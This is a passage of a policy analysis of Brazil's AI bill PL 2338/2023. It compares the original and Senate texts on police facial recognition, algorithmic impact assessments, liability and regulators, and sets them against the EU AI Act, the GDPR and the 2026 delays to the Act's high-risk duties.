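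The Senate text is also stricter in that it covers private users as well as the police. Peck complained at the July hearing that the exceptions in the draft were written for public security, which left the position of shopping centres, banks, schools and stadiums unclear. The final wording has the same problem. The coalition's 2025 proposal would remove all the exceptions but limit the ban to public security, so the ban, read literally, would no longer cover shopping centres.

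The Senate text also fails to assign a risk level to the police uses it permits. The original text classed all biometric identification as high risk, but the only biometric use on the Senate's high-risk list is emotion recognition. Coalizão Direitos na Rede calls this gap a "normative limbo". The Senate text still requires an official to review each match and public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using biometric identification. But unless the permitted uses count as high risk, someone wrongly stopped might have no right to an explanation under the bill. Regulators or the Chamber could fix this by adding those uses to the high-risk list.

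### The 90% figure

Garrote gives no source for the figure that more than 90% of people arrested through facial recognition were Black. It comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of security researchers that counted 151 such arrests in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba in 2019. The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* reports that only 42 cases had information about race or images of the person, so the figure refers to about 38 of 42 people.

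The sample was also concentrated in two states, with Bahia and Rio de Janeiro accounting for almost 89% of the arrests, according to Brasil de Fato. It dates the count to June–October, while The Rio Times gives March–October. A later count by CESeC found 184 arrests in 2019, again more than 90% of them of Black people, and 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022 (Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports both totals). CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said the true number was much higher.

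These figures show whom the police arrested but don't measure how often the software was wrong. Brasil de Fato describes most of the people in the first count as small-time drug dealers, so the software may have identified many of them correctly. The disparity could come from where police put cameras and whose names are in their databases. To measure the disparity properly, researchers would also need to know the racial make-up of the crowds the cameras scanned.

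Claims about error rates need separate evidence. The coalition cites research that found higher error rates for Black people, especially Black women. One study it cites, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that classifies gender from faces, which is a different task from finding someone on a wanted list. More accurate software could reduce wrongful stops, but it would not change arrest patterns that result from how police use it.

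### The algorithmic impact assessment

The algorithmic impact assessment is the main safeguard for high-risk uses that the bill allows. Both texts give it the same purpose, but they differ considerably in how much detail they provide.

The original text required an impact assessment once the preliminary assessment had rated a system high risk. The authority could also order an impact assessment during an investigation. The Senate text requires the assessment to take place before the system reaches the market.

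Both texts make the organisations that build or use the system responsible for the impact assessment. The original required a person or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence", and let the authority decide when outsiders had to do or audit the assessment. The Senate text drops these requirements and divides responsibility according to each organisation's role.

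The original text set out four stages for an impact assessment: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring. Assessors had to record the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, the system's benefits and operating logic, the results of tests for discrimination, and any remaining risk. If harm might be irreversible, they also had to consider incomplete or speculative evidence.

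For a benefits system like the one used for emergency aid, the assessors would have had to estimate how many families could be wrongly refused because of outdated job records and how badly a refusal would hurt them. They could then have proposed updating the records before the agency refused any claims.

The Senate text requires only an assessment of risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce harm and how well those measures work. Regulators will decide the rest. Data Privacy Brasil warns that companies in some sectors could wait longer than others for rules, and that a company acting in good faith could face sanctions for choosing the wrong method. Its proposed amendment would largely restore the original stages.

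The original text let the authority require affected people to take part in the first impact assessment and made public consultation compulsory for updates. This order is odd because people can influence a system more easily before its release. The Senate text leaves regulators to decide when any participation is necessary. Data Privacy Brasil wants a right to participate, which civil society organisations could exercise on behalf of affected groups.

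Both the original and Senate texts require publication of the conclusions of impact assessments, subject to trade secrets. The original required them to cover the system's purpose and context, the measures taken, the remaining risk and any participation by affected groups. The Senate text leaves the details to regulation but provides for a public database of high-risk AI containing the public assessment documents.

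The original text and the Senate text both treat the impact assessment as a continuous process with periodic updates, and the Senate text requires an update at least whenever the system changes significantly. If an unexpected risk to people's rights appeared after release, the original text required the company to tell the authorities and the people affected immediately. The Senate text requires the company to tell the regulator and the other companies involved, but the people affected only "when necessary".

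### Measuring risk by its effect on rights

The impact assessment connects the bill's two approaches by using risk levels to determine who must do an assessment and requiring it to measure effects on people's rights. A company cannot look only at technical failure or its own legal exposure. For instance, wrongful refusals caused by outdated records should count as a risk even if the software runs without a fault.

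Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who addressed the Commission in June 2022, recommended measuring risk in this way rather than weighing risks against benefits, according to the Jean Monnet Chair in Mediterranean Digital Societies and Law's *Hearing of Professor Mantelero at the Brazilian Senate*. The bill follows him only in part, since both texts also count benefits. Someone could still argue that faster payments for most families justify wrongful refusals for a few, though anyone taking a strict rights-based approach would resist that argument.

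Mantelero also wanted the law to define the assessment's scope and parameters and each party's role, but to leave detailed models to guidelines. He feared long templates that companies would complete by ticking boxes. His advice supports the original text's list of contents more than the Senate's brief outline, but it is also a reason not to add much more detail.

Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) point out in *Key Themes in AI Regulation* that the original text did not expressly include collective rights, such as the rights to work and to a healthy environment. An assessment of recruitment software might therefore examine bias against individual applicants but overlook the software's effect on working conditions across an industry.

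### Companies assessing themselves

Companies that assess their own products have a financial interest in finding them safe. But they also know their systems best, and no regulator could study every high-risk product before its release. The assessment can work only if outsiders can check it.

Under the original text, assessors needed functional independence, the authority received their work and could require outside experts, and fines could reach R$50 million per infraction, with a limit of 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. Public bodies must stop using a system whose risks they cannot reduce, but neither text extends this rule to private companies in general, so companies can continue after documenting the remaining risks.

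The Senate text lets the ANPD audit high-risk systems or order audits, and regulators can still reclassify a system. But without the guarantee of independence, much more depends on whether regulators have the staff and information to use these powers. Data Privacy Brasil proposes that sectoral regulators decide when external professionals must conduct or audit an assessment. That would restore one of the original checks, but to cover systems that companies never classified, the Chamber would also have to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again.

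## The EU AI Act and the case for lighter rules

In a comparison for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, Garrote describes Brazil as adding its own tradition of rights to Europe's risk levels. The comparison predates the finished EU AI Act, as European negotiators did not reach a political agreement until 8 December 2023.

The draft EU AI Act gave people fewer rights in May 2023, when Valente was interviewed, than the final law does. The European Commission's 2021 proposal placed duties on companies but gave affected people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The European Parliament voted to add both rights in June 2023, and the final law includes some form of each.

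Brazil's rights-based tradition is partly European. Its 2018 data protection law closely follows the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and both contain an article on automated decisions. Europe therefore has both rights-based and risk-based rules, but mostly keeps them in separate laws. In Adelmant's transcript, Valente says that Brazil's debate on regulating social media platforms at first had little in common with Europe's but later also drew on EU law, in this case the Digital Services Act.

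### Rights under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to have the organisation using an AI system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

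Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must consider the complaint in its work, but the Act does not require it to settle the person's case.

The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, whatever its risk level, unless this is obvious. But it gives individuals no right to contest a decision or have a human review it. Companies and public bodies must ensure human oversight of high-risk systems, but a refused applicant cannot claim that oversight as a right. In *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide to the Senate text from FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, Hortência Ricarte observes that the Act scatters people's rights across its provisions.

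Both versions of the Brazilian bill therefore go further than the Act on rights, even though the Senate limited explanation, contestation and review to high-risk systems. The main exception is credit scoring. The EU classes most credit scoring as high risk, so a European bank customer can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the Senate removed credit scoring from its high-risk list.

### Prohibited uses and impact assessments

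Article 5 of the EU AI Act is stricter than the Senate text in several places. It prohibits harmful manipulation whether it is the system's purpose or its effect, so regulators do not have to prove intent. It bans social scoring by companies as well as by the state. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, whereas the Senate text treats emotion recognition as high risk.

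The EU also limits police use of live facial recognition more tightly than the Senate does. Police may use it to find a suspect only if the offence is listed and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search, and the country must have passed a law allowing such searches. The Senate's exception for arrest warrants needs no such law. A closer copy of the EU AI Act would have protected passers-by better, although the Senate's ban also covers private users and the EU's covers only law enforcement.

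The Senate acted on child sexual abuse material before the EU did. The EU has since added bans on systems that generate this material or non-consensual intimate images, effective from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The European counterpart to the algorithmic impact assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be harmed, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

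A private employer that buys recruitment software does not need to carry out this assessment. The software's developer must still manage risks to fundamental rights, but it cannot know how each employer will use the product. The Brazilian duty covers every high-risk use and includes publishing the conclusions.

### Civil liability

The EU AI Act has no rules on compensating victims. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not require victims of a defective product to prove fault. But it covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost only a benefit payment.

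The original Brazilian text departed furthest from Europe on liability, because it made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without fault and presumed fault for those of other systems. Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission's rapporteur, and Beatriz Kira, a law scholar at the University of Sussex, connect this choice to the rights-based approach. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023), they explain that the bill also provides administrative and judicial means of enforcing its rights.

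Industry objected to the liability rules. CIPL, a law firm's think tank funded partly by more than 85 large companies, argued that liability should depend on how much each party contributed to the harm and how able it was to prevent it. CIPL feared that treating all parties alike would hurt small companies and open-source developers, who publish code for others to use. The original text had already limited each party's liability to its part in the damage. Proving fault is the harder problem, because an outsider may not be able to tell which company in the chain made the mistake.

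The Senate dropped the original liability scheme. Its text leaves consumer claims to the Consumer Defence Code and most others to the Civil Code and special laws. Judges must consider the AI system's autonomy and degree of risk when deciding which regime applies, and they can shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the way the system works makes proof too difficult for the victim. This is still more than the EU AI Act provides, but the two models no longer differ on liability as clearly as Mendes and Kira described in 2023.

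### A family refused a benefit in Europe

Suppose the mother of two in the earlier example lives in an EU country, and an automated system refuses her benefit because of an outdated job record. She could use the GDPR, and also the EU AI Act once its high-risk rules apply.

| What she needs | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, normally within a month | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, with no fixed deadline |
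| A corrected job record | Yes | No |
| Human review | Depends on the safeguards in national law | No individual right |
| A complaint | To the data protection authority, which must handle it and report the outcome | To the market surveillance authority, which need not settle her case |
| Compensation | For damage caused by a breach of the GDPR | No |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A benefits agency would normally need a statute that allows such decisions and protects the people affected.

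If an official had signed the refusal, the agency could argue that the decision was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing an automated score can itself be a decision if the organisation receiving the score relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would also help, because it covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output.

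The EU AI Act lists the use of AI to decide eligibility for public benefits as high risk. But the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a system like the one Brazil used for emergency aid, which matched records against legal criteria. The GDPR would still apply because it does not depend on whether the software counts as AI.

The mother would have much the same protection as under the original Brazilian text, but she would have to combine two European laws with her country's rules on administrative appeals to get it. The GDPR also supports one of the Brazilian drafters' choices. Like the original text's provisions on contestation and review, its Article 22 applies based on how a decision affects the person, not on the system's risk level.

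### The postponed high-risk duties

The EU has delayed much of the Act. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed these dates less than two weeks before the first deadline. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for benefits or recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

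The delay covers the classification rules and the Article 27 assessment. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended Article 113, the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is not among the exceptions, so it formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not yet apply, so a claimant may struggle to use it before December 2027.

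### Sector regulators, small companies and a borrowed law

Pedro Ramos, a lawyer who advises technology and media companies, argued in 2023 that Brazil was importing a European bill that was already under criticism. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, he warned that Brazilians could become test subjects for rules with unknown effects. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties has strengthened this argument. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendments as an attempt to cut the regulatory burden and address acknowledged implementation problems. However, the EU has not abandoned the high-risk duties, and it added new prohibitions in the same regulation.

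Ramos also argued that detailed duties and large fines could make the biggest companies more powerful. A bank can spread the cost of an impact assessment over millions of customers, while a start-up might have to pay for one before it has any revenue. European lawmakers accepted part of this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the 2026 amendments simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones. These changes are evidence that the burden was a real concern and that lawmakers can reduce it without removing the duties from everyone.

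Ramos favored sectoral regulation because he saw AI as a tool that many industries use, not an industry of its own. A health regulator understands medical devices, and a central bank understands lending. He complained that the Commission of Jurists had heard too little from sectors such as agriculture, aerospace and energy. He also thought companies could more easily gain influence over a single central regulator, and that such a regulator might push prosecutors and courts aside.

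The last point is weak, because the original text expressly allowed individual and collective claims in court. Sectoral regulation also leaves gaps. Employers in every industry use recruitment software, and a welfare agency may have no specialist regulator to check its databases. The Senate text addresses this by making the data protection authority (ANPD) responsible where no sectoral regulator exists.

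Ramos did not want to return to Bill 21/20 because he considered it too broad and thought it had too little on bias and discrimination. He called PL 2338/2023 the most complete of the proposals before the Senate. Figueira and colleagues describe another camp that wanted minimal state intervention and self-regulation by companies.

### Pontes's text and the industry comments

Senator Marcos Pontes proposed much deeper cuts in December 2023. Mendes and Kira called his replacement text a setback and said it removed the chapters on the rights of affected people, on governance and on algorithmic impact assessment.

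Mendes had overseen the draft that Pontes wanted to replace, so she was not a neutral critic. But even someone who doesn't favor a rights-based law has reason to object to dropping the assessments. Mendes and Kira call the assessment the foundation of any risk-based approach. Pontes later asked for a committee to keep the risk tables up to date. It would need evidence about how systems affect people, and assessments are one of the main ways to get it. The text the Senate passed a year later kept all three subjects.

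CIPL asked for narrower changes. It supported scaling duties to risk and praised the original text for counting benefits as well as risks in impact assessments. But it wanted to limit the right to an explanation to higher-risk systems, and it opposed a duty to reconsider low-risk decisions no matter how burdensome the review. It warned that the definition of AI could cover a sophisticated Excel sheet whose logic humans had written and controlled. It also wanted companies to be able to show that a use listed as high-risk was not high-risk in their case, or that a prohibited use did not pose an excessive risk.

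The Senate text moved towards CIPL's position on the scope of the rights and on reclassifying systems, but it does not let companies contest a prohibition in the same way.

### Whether Brazil copied Europe

Mendes and Kira accept that the two laws share a lot, including similar lists of high-risk uses and bans on some social scoring. But they deny that Brazil simply transplanted the European text or yielded to the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. Their main evidence is the bill's rights and liability rules.

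They also point out that copying the EU Act would have left a gap in Brazil. The EU decided not to class social media recommendation systems as high-risk because the Digital Services Act already covers their wider risks, but Brazil had no comparable platform law.

Mendes returned to the question in July 2025 in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, written with Bruno Bioni, another member of the Commission, and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida. They argue that critics cannot simply apply their complaints about the EU AI Act to the Senate text. They say Europe chose a prescriptive law with centralised supervision, while Brazil relies on its existing sectoral agencies, with the ANPD as coordinator. They also cite former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that rigid rules could make Europe less competitive.

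Ramos objected to a central regulator in the original text, and the reliance on sectoral agencies answers much of that complaint. The article overstates the contrast with Europe, since EU countries can also use sectoral authorities to enforce parts of the Act. It also overstates how much Brazil regulates AI after the fact, because the Senate text requires an impact assessment before a high-risk system reaches the market.

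Coordination among regulators also needs further legislation. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reports that the government has sent Congress a complementary bill to create the national system of AI regulation. The newspaper argues that the main bill, as it stands, could reduce the predictability it is meant to provide.

The 2025 article also departs from Mendes's earlier view that being affected by a system is enough to give someone rights. She and her co-authors describe a model in which both rights and duties become stronger as risk rises. Their example is an AI system for irrigation and fertiliser, which would need neither explainability nor an impact assessment. Few people would object to that exemption, but the closed social media account would be a harder test of the model.

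Bioni and colleagues point to Pix, Brazil's popular instant-payment system, which developed under close central bank supervision. Pix shows that regulation and innovation can coexist, but it was a public project, so it doesn't show how private AI developers would act under the bill. Data Privacy Brasil's *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil* offers weaker evidence. The organisation, which Bioni founded, asked ChatGPT to play a lobbyist and got the claim that regulation would kill innovation. This shows that the argument is familiar but doesn't refute it.

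### The cost of rights at every risk level

Supporters and critics of the bill mostly accept that riskier systems should carry heavier duties. They disagree about whether the protection from rights that apply to every system would justify the burden. CIPL expects low-risk services with many users to receive too many requests. FIEMG defends the Senate's decision to limit human review to high-risk systems because reviewing every automated decision could be expensive and complex, but it concedes that a system outside that category can still affect someone significantly. Neither organisation estimates how much it would cost to apply the rights to every system.

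European platform law provides a partial test. If a social network closes an account, the Digital Services Act entitles the owner to reasons and a free complaint procedure, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. These rights apply whatever the software's risk level. The EU exempts most small platforms from the complaint procedure, which suggests that lawmakers considered the cost excessive for small companies but not for large ones.

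Brazil's emergency aid programme cannot settle the question, because both versions of the bill class benefit decisions as high-risk. Companies' records under the data protection law would be better evidence, since they could show how many people ask for a review of a low-risk decision, what each review costs and how often it changes the result.

### Whether existing law is enough

The other dispute is over the rights Brazilians already have. FIEMG points out that Article 20 of the data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. But the law does not require a human to do the review, so a company could answer a request by running another automated check. The 2018 wording did require a human, but the government removed the requirement, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it.

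The data protection law also exempts processing solely for public security, so it offers little protection against police facial recognition. Consumer law was enough to win the ViaQuatro case, but it would rarely help a family in a dispute with a welfare agency, because the family is not buying a service.

The emergency aid programme is limited evidence against existing law because it began in April 2020, and the data protection law did not take effect until September. The early refusals came before anyone could use that law's rights, so they don't show that those rights would have failed.

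Some deputies evidently think consumers need more. Mann (2026) reports in *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* that, besides human review, the consumer bill the Chamber's science committee approved in June 2026 would require companies to disclose their use of AI and audit their systems for bias. TeleSíntese adds that the bill covers data deletion.

Existing institutions have begun regulating AI before Congress has passed a general law. Startupi reports that companies had to adapt to strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 elections while the AI bill stalled. In the Inter-American Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*, Paiva describes a model in which courts and regulators shape the rules during the debate. This supports the view that Brazil can control some uses of AI without a general law, but the electoral court's rules don't protect people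 applying for jobs or benefits. Paiva also warns that the ANPD's budget, staff and expertise must keep pace with its growing responsibilities, which already extend beyond data protection.
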